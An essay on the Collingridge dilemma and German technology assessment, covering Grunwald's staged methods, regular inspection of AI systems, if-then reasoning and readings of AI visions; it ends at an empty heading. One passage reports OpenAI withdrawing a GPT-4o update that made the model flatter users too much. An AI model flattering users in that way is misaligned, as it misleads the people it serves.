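# The Collingridge dilemma and fast-moving AI: the view from Karlsruhe's Institute for Technology Assessment (ITAS)

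## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and why does it matter to technology assessment?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know how it will affect society, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain and described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on AI policy still start from it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. The dilemma matters most to technology assessment (TA), which studies the possible consequences of a technology to inform decisions about it, because this research is useful only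 if it arrives while those decisions are still open.

To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on there is an information problem, because the effects depend on how people will come to use the technology. Later there is a power problem, because other technologies, firms and habits have adjusted to the new technology, and changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses the political side of entrenchment, which is that a widely used technology has gained constituencies with an interest in keeping it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge's own formulation, which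 ends "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This wording leaves late control possible, and much of the later argument depends on that.

Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument, but Croy (1996) did in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they unfold. Early forecasts are unreliable, and a technology is hard to change once it has developed, so both approaches fail. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise.

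### The motor car in 1908 and after

Collingridge's example was the motor car, which he thought was easy to change in 1908, when its effects were impossible to foresee. This claim can be checked against Hansard (1908), the official report of British parliamentary debates. On 20 July, members of the House of Commons questioned John Burns, the minister for local government, about cars and complained of dust, speed and ruined road surfaces. One wanted no new registrations for cars able to exceed twenty miles an hour, another wanted to ban cars able to exceed fifteen from the public highway, and a third wanted a compulsory mechanical governor. Burns said he had received sixty-nine applications from local authorities for lower speed limits. Two years earlier, according to Hansard for 1906, a rural council in Devon had complained that dust from cars was damaging crops.

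These politicians were concerned and had ideas, and they were discussing a rule on the design of cars when there were few cars to alter. But nobody in the exchange mentioned exhaust. Croy lists air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources and changes in social life as effects that were unforeseeable in 1908. On this evidence, the information problem is mainly that people see the first harms and miss the later ones. One member asked the minister to have local authorities tar all the roads, which would have settled the dust and also made the roads better for driving. When he made the request, he remarked that it was "impossible to do away with motor cars entirely", which suggests that some people already felt the power problem at a date Collingridge counted as early.

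*Autogeddon or autoheaven* (2023) reconstructs British figures from the early twentieth century to 2019 for the number of cars, road length, road deaths, fuel consumption and emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. Emissions were significant from the industry's early years, but successful remediation came only in the late twentieth century, which illustrates the power problem. The study also found that the ratio of deaths to cars responded rapidly to legislation, so some effects of an entrenched technology can still be changed quickly even when others cannot.

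### Three assumptions

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify assumptions about time, knowledge and power that the dilemma depends on, and they doubt each of them.

The dilemma rests on an assumption that innovation runs in a line from research to market, with an early stage and a late one. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. If products in use instead feed back into research, and new versions keep replacing old ones, the chance to steer the technology does not expire at one moment, and the dilemma becomes a trade-off that returns with each version. The dilemma remains because the roads, standards and habits that grew up around one version carry over to the next.

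In the dilemma, knowledge means only factual, preferably quantitative, knowledge of future effects. Liebert and Schmidt answer that much present-day research is "technoscience", science that pursues technical purposes from the start, and that assessors can examine those purposes and potentials while funders are still setting the agenda. If they are right, assessors have something to study before any effects appear. But purposes reveal little about side effects, such as the smog from cars, which no car maker in 1908 intended.

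The last assumption concerns who controls technology. Liebert and Schmidt read Collingridge as picturing politicians who act on technology from outside, through laws and central authority. If researchers, companies and other participants also shape a technology from within, they can still make many small corrections after it is too late for a large one. Weakening the assumption about power does not settle whether they would make those corrections in anyone's interest but their own. Liebert and Schmidt want to work with the dilemma, and they doubt that anyone can eliminate it completely.

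### Collingridge's remedy: decisions that people can correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people can never prove a decision right, only discover that it is wrong. In standard decision theory, a decision-maker attaches probabilities to the possible outcomes and picks the option with the best expected result. Collingridge objected that early in the life of a technology nobody can even list the outcomes, so people must decide under ignorance. Since mistakes will happen and nobody knows what form they will take, the sensible aim is to limit the damage they do.

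He called the property he wanted corrigibility; correctability is the plainer word. A decision has it, in the definition that Croy quotes, when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and when its costs are small and people can remove them soon and at little expense. Four things therefore count:

- the time it takes to notice a mistake
- the cost of watching for it
- the damage it does meanwhile
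- the time and money needed to put it right

Collingridge held that making correctable decisions, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open were all the same policy.

The policy can be applied in practice because some technologies are clearly less flexible than others. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs Collingridge looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. An operator with many small power stations can close one and learn from it, while a country with a few giant ones is committed to them for decades. Small units forgo economies of scale, however, so this flexibility costs money.

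He also described how planners give up flexibility through a process he called the hedging circle. Energy planners, afraid of shortages, make a generous forecast of demand and build large plants to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because supply is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right. Each time, building another large plant seems safer than building smaller ones or saving energy.

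Croy objects that correctability costs money, and a developer must decide how much to spend on it. That depends on what monitoring will cost and how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know early on. In 1908, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Knowing that mistakes are inevitable doesn't help, because they may be trivial. Collingridge replied that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This seems half right. Planners can know lead time and unit size at the design stage and use them to rank designs by how easy they are to correct. But deciding how much to spend on a more correctable design requires some prediction, if only a rough one. Croy proposes only that developers always keep some correctable options among the alternatives under development. Liebert and Schmidt add that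 applying Collingridge's criteria strictly might leave no new technologies at all.

Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to anticipate the effects of their work and involve the public. They found many citations of the dilemma but little engagement with the rest of Collingridge's thought. His remedy, correctability, survived in part under the name "responsiveness". The literature left out his debt to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small steps negotiated among the people affected, and with it his distrust of experts whose work serves the organisations that commission it. Genus and Stirling want to recover these ideas. They would judge a technology more by qualities that people can inspect now, such as openness and reversibility, and less by forecasts of its consequences.

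Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for not saying how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could prevail against stronger interests. They object that his talk of "control" suggests a machine with an operator standing outside it. They also find his preference for small steps hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand large and urgent ones. They argue that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains.

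### Technology assessment and its German institutions

TA is older than Collingridge's book. In 1972 the US Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology (quoted in Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025, *Back to the Roots*, a collection of early German writings on TA). According to *Aligning sustainability assessment with responsible research and innovation*, the aim was "reducing the costs of trial and error learning" by anticipating problems. Collingridge had the same aim, but he proposed accepting errors and making them easier to undo. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) still treats the dilemma as a choice between these two strategies, anticipation and incrementalism.

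*Tragedies of Technology* (2026) describes an initial belief among the founders of technology assessment (TA) that assessors could fully know a technology's consequences and that full control would follow. Critics challenged this belief early, practice did not support it, and the field turned to the limits of its knowledge and to the participation of citizens and interest groups. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. By then TA had spread to Europe, where the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) has linked parliamentary TA offices since 1990.

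The German parliament, the Bundestag, decided in 1989 to set up such an office, and the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) opened in 1990. Grunwald and colleagues report that the Bundestag's stated reason was that parliament must help to exploit the opportunities of new technologies and minimise their risks. TAB studies technologies for the parliament, usually at the request of committees. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) runs it through its Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), the largest German research institute in the field. ITAS, which dates from 1995, studies particular technologies and also works on the theory and methods of assessment. Armin Grunwald, a physicist who turned to philosophy, has headed ITAS since October 1999 and TAB since 2002. He is due to retire in 2027.

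TAB gives parliament options but does not recommend one. In *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), an interview with an ITAS colleague, Grunwald says these options usually concern regulation, public funding, incentives for innovation and the rebuilding of infrastructure. Choosing among them means weighing safety against jobs or competitiveness, and voters have given that task to members of parliament. TAB serves the whole parliament, so it would also lose the trust of members on the other side if it backed one side before a vote. The rule reflects an old worry in German TA about whether scientists can advise politicians without governing in their place, which Grunwald and colleagues trace through the debates of the 1980s and 1990s.

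*Social Control of Technological Risks* judges that TA has rarely managed to inform collective decisions about risk in advance, and that TA has often turned to easier questions or become a mere procedure. But the article also argues that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm through familiar flows of material and energy, which regulators understand even when the technology is unfamiliar. Rare and complicated failures are hard to foresee in civil aviation and nuclear power, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the capability itself is diffuse and ill defined, conditions that fit AI better than they fit the motor car.

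TA also has trouble proving its worth. In a 1994 essay that Grunwald and colleagues reprint, the sociologist Gotthard Bechmann pointed out that if people heed a warning, nobody can tell whether the harm would have occurred, and if they ignore it and the harm occurs, the warning was useless. In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann goes further and objects to defining TA as the successful answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because anyone who expects a solution already treats the future as something to design.

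Grunwald thinks the dilemma is exaggerated, and the value of technology assessment depends on his being at least partly right. A report that sets out options is useful only if parliament can still choose among them and the assessors can tell how their consequences would differ. Under a strict reading of the dilemma, these conditions are never met at the same time, so TAB's reports would always be either guesswork or too late.

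## Why does Grunwald call the dilemma exaggerated, and does his answer hold for AI?

Grunwald called the dilemma exaggerated in a 2010 article about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Ethicists had begun to debate nanotechnology while most of its applications were still imaginary, and Nordmann and other critics thought they were running ahead of the science. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) summarises the critics' complaint that ethicists treated hypothetical scenarios as if they raised actual moral problems, which could divert effort from more pressing ones. But ethicists who wait for the facts are criticised for arriving too late to do more than fix problems. Grunwald replied that ethicists need not choose between early and late, because they can do different things at different times.

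Grunwald and Frigo returned to this reply in their 2026 interview. Frigo asked whether it works only for nanotechnology, and Grunwald said that it applies to all groundbreaking technologies at an early stage, among them synthetic biology, climate engineering and care robots. His reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. If assessors could only ever be too early or too late, technology assessment would be impossible.
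2. Assessors do assess technologies, and their work is useful.
3. The dilemma must therefore contain a mistake, which is the sharp division between an early stage without knowledge and a late stage without influence.
4. Knowledge about a technology grows by degrees, so assessors are always somewhere in between.
5. They can give guidance at every stage if they ask questions that the available knowledge can answer, and use methods that suit those questions.

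Grunwald's answer is weakest where he claims that technology assessment (TA) is useful. He says that TA "works in practice and does its job", and institutes do write assessments and parliaments do order them. But this only shows that people can study a young technology, which Collingridge never denied. His claim was that they would not know enough to steer it. To answer him, Grunwald needs cases in which assessors changed what happened to a technology.

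Grunwald also states the dilemma more strongly than Collingridge did. In his summary, the money and effort already spent make late changes unfeasible, rather than just costly and slow. He accepts half of the dilemma outright, saying that reliable knowledge of consequences is missing at early stages and that this half "fully applies" there. So the two men disagree less than the word "exaggerated" suggests. Grunwald's objection is to the inference that assessors who cannot predict consequences have nothing to offer.

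### Three stages and their methods

| Stage | What people know | Methods | What assessors can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Visions and expectations, but nothing reliable about consequences | Hermeneutic TA, vision assessment | Clear terms, and an account of what is new and what is at stake |
| Middle | Fields of application, possible products, first ideas about consequences | Scenarios | Advice on innovation strategies and policy |
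| Late | Roadmaps and specific designs | Constructive TA, systems analysis, value-sensitive design, responsible innovation | Knowledge and ethical reflection for engineers who are still at work |

The early methods examine how people describe and imagine a future technology, so they need no facts about its effects. In constructive TA, assessors bring designers together with users and other affected groups while the design can still change. Value-sensitive design turns values such as privacy into technical requirements.

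How a parliament can use the results depends on the stage. Whether companies should use nanoparticles to make food last longer is a concrete question, and assessors can answer it with options for regulation, labelling and consumer protection. Early work on human enhancement, the technical improvement of healthy bodies and minds, can do little more than clarify what people are arguing about. Grunwald admits that the more speculative the consequences are, the less they can guide political decisions. In a book chapter that restates the 2010 argument, he calls reflection on speculative futures explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, and says it includes the interpretation of texts, the study of human nature and the theory of knowledge.

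De Jong worked out a similar scheme in more detail, using a scale that NASA developed to measure how mature a technology is. The scale runs from basic research at level 1 to a product on the market at level 9. Up to level 3, ethicists should mainly study the meanings people attach to a technology. From level 4 they should also study its likely outcomes, and from level 7 outcomes matter most. Quantum sensors are close to use, so ethicists should examine what the sensors will do, while for quantum computers they should generally examine people's visions of the technology.

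De Jong, however, allows a possible exception. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Nobody has built such a machine, but specialists are already preparing replacements for that encryption. The damage could be so severe that an uncertain forecast may justify action. Grunwald's scheme doesn't cover this case, because he matches methods to how much people know and not to how much they could lose.

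### From knowledge to influence

Matching methods to stages helps with the information problem but much less with the power problem. Even Grunwald's late stage is a design stage, with engineers still discussing roadmaps. None of his stages covers a technology that millions of people already depend on, the situation that worried Collingridge. Control also takes more than knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as requirements. An institute such as ITAS can supply some of the competence, but only a state has the legal authority.

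Nanotechnology is a fair test, since Grunwald devised the scheme for it and ethicists had started early. When he looked for their influence after about ten years of debate, he found hardly any trace of ethical deliberation in the field's research agenda or roadmaps. He did find effects around the technology. Ethicists had called early for research into whether nanoparticles are toxic and had helped start a public discussion of risks and labelling.

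The nanotechnology debate failed if its aim was to change the technology, but Grunwald counts it as a success because it left society better prepared. The call for toxicity research is the more convincing part of his case, since regulators can use the findings once there are products to regulate. His scheme therefore has some practical use. The debate is evidence that early work prepares people to control a technology later, but not that they will have the power to do so.

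Grunwald sometimes argues more strongly for early action. In Naratek's *Identifying technology risks in time*, an interview that touches on AI and emotions, he said that society urgently needs to start regulating large corporations' new technologies at an early stage. If early assessments cannot guide political decisions, it is unclear what such regulation would be based on. One option is to regulate how companies behave, for instance by requiring them to test their products and publish the results, because these duties do not depend on forecasting the consequences.

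### Automated vehicles: missing knowledge or missing goals

Collingridge and Grunwald both start from a lack of knowledge about consequences. Jens Schippl, a researcher at ITAS, doubts that this is the main obstacle for self-driving vehicles in Germany. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, collected no new data, but sorted existing research into five kinds of knowledge, adapted from Grunwald, to see where the gaps were:

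- empirical knowledge of how the transport system works today
- prospective knowledge of possible futures
- normative knowledge of goals and the reasons for them
- hermeneutic knowledge of the beliefs behind people's positions
- instrumental knowledge of which measures work

Researchers know a fair amount about the possible futures of automated driving. If automated cars are mostly private, traffic will probably grow. Buses and trains may then lose passengers, cut their services and lose more passengers. Automated shared taxis and small buses could instead strengthen public transport, especially in rural areas. Nobody knows which future will prevail, but the range is limited.

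Germans do not agree on which future they want. The country's climate law requires the transport sector to emit 48 percent less in 2030 than in 1990, and Germany aims to have fifteen million electric cars by 2030, but neither target settles how much people should drive. Some Germans regard the car as indispensable, while others want far fewer cars, especially in cities. A 2021 law on automated driving suits operators of supervised fleets but sets no clear targets for introducing the vehicles. Schippl concludes that even perfect knowledge of the consequences would not resolve this lack of agreement, which is probably a more serious problem than the lack of knowledge.

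Schippl compares automated vehicles with electric cars and with blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. People will use electric cars much as they use cars now, and German politicians largely want them to. Proposals for blockchain in transport vary so much that nobody can say how far its effects would reach. Automated vehicles lie between these extremes, and Schippl argues that they would move closer to electric cars if Germany agreed on its goals. A rule that allowed them only in public transport would eliminate many possible futures, so assessors would have less to predict. Some ignorance may therefore come from political indecision, which is an important correction to Collingridge, who treated ignorance as a feature of the early stage.

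Still, a selective literature review cannot show whether missing knowledge or missing agreement on goals is the larger obstacle. Schippl also notes that few researchers have studied how a future of private or shared self-driving cars would come about, which is a gap in knowledge. The conclusion does not carry over to AI as a whole, because Schippl groups AI with blockchain as technologies whose uses are too open-ended to define. For AI, both the knowledge and the agreed goals are missing. But a self-driving car is itself an application of AI, so the uncertainty shrinks considerably once someone decides what an AI system is for.

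People can also agree on a goal without expecting to reach it. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 experts on European AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts considered some policies, such as more citizen participation, desirable but unlikely. They also agreed that the durability of European AI rules will depend more on enforcement than on technical detail. The group was small, and only two people from industry answered in one round and one in the other, so the results are better evidence of what policy specialists think than of what will happen. Still, the answers suggest that better knowledge and agreed goals would not be enough without authorities that have the staff and the will to act.

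### One model at several stages

A scheme of stages works best when a technology passes through them in order. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of the language models behind ChatGPT, does not. A few months after its release, such a model is at every stage in Grunwald's scheme and at one that he leaves out:

- Researchers are still finding out what the model can do and how it works, which calls for early-stage methods.
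- Schools, law firms and hospitals are trying out new uses, and assessors could write scenarios for them.
- The company is revising the model and designing its successor, so constructive TA and value-sensitive design apply.
- Millions of people already rely on the model for their work, and the scheme has no method for that.

Grunwald has a good reply in the 2010 passage that he and Frigo quote, where he ties the method to the problem at hand and to the quality of the available knowledge. On this reading, the stages belong to questions rather than to technologies. Whether a hospital should let a model summarise patient records is a late-stage question, which assessors can answer with tests and existing law. What it would mean for people to prefer a chatbot's company to a friend's is an early-stage question, even though the chatbot is in daily use. The scheme still works in this form, but assessors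 must then use all the methods at once, and a new version of the model can make their results obsolete.

Dividing the work by question also leaves out the concentration of power. In the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 55 percent of the experts who answered the first round named this as a particular concern for democratic societies. No study of a single use would reveal it, because power concentrates when hospitals, schools and ministries each reasonably decide to buy from the same few companies.

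The owner of an AI model can revise it while it is in use and change it for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update made the model flatter users too much. A car maker in 1908 could not have altered every car on the road in a week. This counts against the claim that mass use always makes a technology hard to change. But the company alone made the decision, and withdrawing the faulty version did not change people's reliance on the product.

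### Regular inspection after release

Before ChatGPT existed, Grunwald had already proposed a way to deal with AI systems in use. In April 2021 the European Commission presented a draft law that sorted AI systems by risk, or "criticality". It would ban some systems, set conditions for others before they went on sale, and leave the rest alone. In *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021), an interview with acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, Grunwald argued that this was not enough. A low rating means only that assessors expect little harm at the outset. Buyers and users may surprise them, for example by finding new uses or misusing the system, and machine learning can change the system in ways nobody intended.

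He used cars as his model for AI. Drivers trust their brakes partly because the brakes work and partly because manufacturers, workshops and the TÜV, the German inspection associations, vouch for them. He said AI systems likewise need approval, a record of reliable service and regular checks by "some kind of TÜV".

Collingridge would have welcomed regular checks. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted scrutiny to continue even after a technology was entrenched. He also warned that dogmatism grows when monitoring is light or when the monitors lack an independent view. This is a reason to prefer an outside inspector to a company's own tests.

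But monitoring was only part of Collingridge's remedy. Inspection can catch a mistake sooner and so limit the damage, but how difficult and expensive the mistake is to correct depends on earlier decisions. Genus and Stirling note that he also recommended keeping options open, preferring low fixed costs and choosing technology that tolerates error. For example, a hospital can stop using a model that fails inspection if it has kept another way to process its records, but it may have to carry on with the faulty model if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. De Jong observes that flexibility in practice is often reduced to periodic evaluation, as it would be if regular inspection were adopted without these other measures.

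The comparison with cars has limits too. A TÜV inspector has a list of parts, knows how each one fails and can take one car off the road without disturbing other drivers. Nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model does, and withdrawing it would affect all its users at once. German cars usually go for inspection every two years, and a company may replace its model several times in that period. It would make more sense to inspect a model whenever the company changes it substantially, which is feasible because the company knows when it releases an update. Inspectors would still need to watch how people use the model between updates, since Grunwald argued that much of the risk comes from use.

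### When development outruns reflection

Frigo also asked in the interview what becomes of the dilemma when technology develops fast, and Grunwald conceded that speed is a problem. He said that digitalisation and global competition are shortening innovation cycles, while assessment "simply needs time" to analyse a technology, compare alternatives and find justifiable criteria. Without that time, society could slowly lose its capacity for reflection, and assessment would always come too late. He said this would be the ultimate victory of technology determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. He added that he was not predicting this, but that acceleration could become ruinous for any attempt to shape technology by social values.

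Grunwald argues that assessment is never too early or too late but always in between. If, as he concedes, acceleration can make assessment too late, then "always" is wrong, and the middle ground exists only as long as a technology changes more slowly than people can assess it and act on the result. His claim that the dilemma is exaggerated therefore holds for slow technologies but may not hold for fast ones. Ojanen and colleagues think the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, but they say this as background to their survey and did not test it.

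OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the European Commission had presented its draft AI law. Lawmakers were still negotiating, so they could still add rules for general-purpose models before adopting the law in 2024. By 2025, Ojanen and colleagues note, the Commission was already proposing to loosen its digital rules in response to geopolitical competition. In 2026 developers replace their leading models within months. A law that takes three years to pass will therefore apply to several generations of models that its drafters never saw, and a careful study of one model's social effects is likely to appear after the model's successor has been released. For individual models, the danger Grunwald describes is already close to normal. Laws on liability, hospital procedures and school examinations change much more slowly, so assessors still have time to inform decisions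 about them.

Assessors can also do some of the work in advance. In his lecture slides *Emerging and enabling technologies*, Michael Decker of ITAS (2023) describes the conflict between thorough analysis and urgent decisions. He recalls that during the first phase of the Covid pandemic, new findings about contagion led to measures such as school closures virtually the next day. His answer is a standing base of knowledge about causes and effects, which assessors build up over years of research and draw on when a decision is urgent. It lets them quickly justify which facts matter and which they can leave out. This should work for the effects of automation on jobs, which researchers have studied for a long time. It will help least where an AI system does something without precedent.

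The pace of development can also be influenced. Grunwald attributes the acceleration partly to competition, which Collingridge had already named as an obstacle. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that rivals end up competing to improve one technology and stop looking for alternatives. In the interview, Grunwald asks only that assessors monitor the speed of development. The approval he demanded in 2021 would go further if regulators also required it for major updates, because companies would then have to wait for the assessors.

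## What can assessment say about AI's future without predicting it?

The founders of technology assessment (TA) hoped to predict what new technologies would do. Grunwald gives up that aim in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, because nobody can observe future events or deduce them by logic. As he says in his interview with Frigo, there are no data from the future. Assessors use models and theories instead, but these describe today's regularities and fail if those regularities end.

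People also act on forecasts and so change what happens. In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* of a world without birds, because the pesticide DDT was killing them. Her warning alarmed the public, governments restricted DDT, and the birds survived. A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, draws on earlier research for the example of Moore's law, the claim that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years. Each chip maker expected its rivals to keep that pace, so it did not dare fall behind.

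Prediction works without data from the future when the underlying regularities are stable and nobody can change the outcome by reacting to the forecast. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses to the second. AI meets neither condition, because its abilities change with every model, and companies and governments respond to the forecasts.

Grunwald therefore studies "present futures", the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term for the pictures of the future that people hold today. A "future present" is what will actually happen, which nobody can study yet. For example, the claim that AI will run most offices by 2035 is a present future, which someone made with today's knowledge and for today's reasons.

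Present futures have effects even if they never come true. West German planners imagined an almost endless supply of nuclear energy and built a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar for about seven billion marks. Their vision also helped the anti-nuclear movement grow. Acceptance of nuclear power collapsed during construction, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster, and the finished reactor never went into operation.

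Assessors can take a present future apart. Grunwald lists its possible ingredients, roughly from the firmest to the most speculative. The examples from AI are added here:

- established knowledge, such as test results for a current model
- estimates that current knowledge supports, such as the number of clerks who will retire
- values, such as a belief that people should do less routine work
- the assumption that other things will stay the same
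- assumptions that people simply posit, such as the absence of a major war
- utopias and speculation, such as a world without work

Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* explains that once assessors have separated the ingredients of a future, they can check how well founded each one is and compare the whole future with others.

### Three modes of orientation

What assessors can offer depends on how far the pictures of the future diverge. Grunwald distinguishes three modes of orientation, by which he means ways in which thinking about the future can guide a decision:

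1. **Forecast.** If well-founded pictures largely agree, decision-makers can rely on the shared picture and look for the best decision within it. Forecasts of pupil numbers, for example, help authorities to plan schools and train teachers.
2. **Scenarios.** If the pictures differ within limits, assessors describe several possible futures, and decision-makers look for measures that would work in most of them. The choice between private and shared self-driving cars is a case of this kind.
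3. **Hermeneutic reading.** If the pictures diverge so widely that nobody can say which ones to exclude, assessors interpret them and ask what they reveal about the people who hold them.

These modes resemble the methods in Grunwald's three-stage scheme, but they depend on disagreement rather than on a technology's age. In *On "not having a future"*, Sand (2019) stresses that the hermeneutic mode still gives policymakers orientation, though of a different kind.

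Grunwald treats the disagreement as information about the present. "The divergence of futures reflects the plurality of the present", he wrote in an article that Futures Garden quotes. But people can also disagree because some are better informed than others. A question about AI may look entirely open only because careless forecasts circulate alongside careful ones, so assessors have to judge the evidence before they choose a mode.

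### If-then statements

In the interview with Frigo, Grunwald describes the results of an assessment as "complex sets of if/then-chains". Assessors vouch that each "then" follows from its "if". They must disclose every "if", because hidden assumptions cause misunderstandings and make ideology harder to criticise. But they have no mandate to put the "ifs" into force, which is a matter for democratic deliberation and legitimate decision-makers.

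In an invented example, staff at a benefits office spend 600 hours a week drafting decisions on applications. One third of the decisions are rejections, which take as long to draft as approvals. A parliamentary committee asks what would change if a language model wrote the drafts.

| If | Then | Who can settle the "if" |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts every decision, and checking a draft takes half as long as writing one | The office saves 300 hours a week | Researchers, by running a trial |
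| The law requires an official to write every rejection | The saving falls to 200 hours | Parliament |
| The ministry uses the saving to cut posts | The office costs less, but applicants wait as long as before | The ministry and parliament |
| The ministry keeps all the posts | Applicants wait less, but staff costs stay the same | The ministry and parliament |
| Beginners stop drafting routine cases | The office may later lack people who can spot the model's mistakes | The office's managers |

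These rows show the committee that job losses depend on staffing policy as well as on the model, without predicting how many clerks will lose their jobs. They also stay useful for longer than a forecast would. If a new model halves the checking time again, assessors must recalculate the hours, but the choice between fewer posts and shorter waits remains.

Leaving the "ifs" to democracy works for only some of the rows. Parliament can decide who writes rejections, but not how long checking takes. Until someone runs the trial, the committee needs to know whether "half as long" is a cautious or an optimistic guess, and an if-then statement does not contain that information.

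### Nordmann's attack on speculative ethics

If-then statements can also mislead, as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in 2007 about the ethics of nanotechnology. One of his examples, which Mehnert repeats, is that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the device would threaten privacy. People then debate privacy and forget that nobody has shown the connection to be possible. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, explains that an untested possibility thus becomes a mandate for action now, which makes the imagined future seem inevitable.

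Grunwald took this criticism seriously and wrote that, if it was right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided. But he did not think ethicists should ignore speculation. His main example in *Shaping the present* is the molecular assembler, a machine imagined by the engineer Eric Drexler that would build any object atom by atom. Grunwald considers it proven that the machine is not feasible. Yet the idea helped establish nanotechnology as a research field and attract public money for it. The American funding programme took the title "Shaping the World Atom by Atom".

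Grunwald avoided the error that Nordmann described by asking why people believe in assemblers and what they do because of that belief, instead of what assemblers would do to society. The belief and its effects already exist, so an assessor can study them. This is the basic idea of hermeneutic TA. According to Mehnert, Nordmann later made a similar proposal, that people should say someone here is imagining a different world instead of calling the imagined future a different world. They can then discuss whether they would want to live in that world without treating it as a prediction. In 2023 Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand edited a book on hermeneutics and technology together.

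Grunwald also concluded that people are responsible for the stories they spread about the future. In *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (2017; NEST stands for "new and emerging science and technology"), he argues that the first story about a technology strongly shapes the debate and that later contributors can change it only gradually. The biologist Craig Venter, for instance, presented synthetic biology as a solution to the world's energy problem. Assessors bear this responsibility too, because they produce and use such stories as well as observing them. For example, an institute takes part in the debate about AI when it publishes a scenario in which the technology causes mass unemployment.

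### How assessors read a vision

Vision assessment examines the content, assumptions and influence of a particular vision. Hermeneutic TA asks more broadly how a technology acquires its meaning and what this reveals about the present. In both, assessors ask who created a vision, for what purpose and from which ingredients. Mehnert, who works at the Austrian Institute of Technology, found the usual lists of questions overwhelming and arranged them in three steps, which he adapted from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative:

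1. **Prefiguration.** Assessors identify the cultural ideas, hopes and fears that the vision draws on, and what it leaves out. A study that Mehnert cites found that the US government saw itself as containing the dangers of nuclear power, while the South Korean government saw nuclear power as a path to growth.
2. **Configuration.** They examine how the authors constructed the vision, including its medium, genre and metaphors. A text can promise that everyone will be happy, but a film has to show what that happiness looks like. Science fiction needs conflict, so its technology often becomes the villain.
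3. **Refiguration.** They trace how people respond to the vision, for example who supports or opposes it, who gains funding and which concepts change their meaning.

These responses become part of the culture from which the next vision starts, so the steps form a circle. Mehnert leaves the method for each step open, so assessors may analyse texts and images, map networks of people or observe work in laboratories.

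The steps can be applied to the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Most of the material here comes from *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The letter draws on an old idea of the machine as a rival, dating back at least to Alan Turing's test of whether a computer could pass for a person. It is a public appeal with famous signatories, and it warns of "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. A second appeal soon followed, putting the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

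Hermeneutic TA has its own bias. Sand points out that assessors have mostly studied the visions of a small group of well-off, highly educated men from the northern hemisphere. He describes a 1977 meeting of space enthusiasts in Los Angeles, where an advocate of space colonies spoke to about a thousand people while laid-off workers outside held signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". The workers also had a vision of a good future, but it attracted less attention. Assessors of AI should therefore also ask what office workers want, not only what company founders and their critics predict.

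### The review of existential-risk futures

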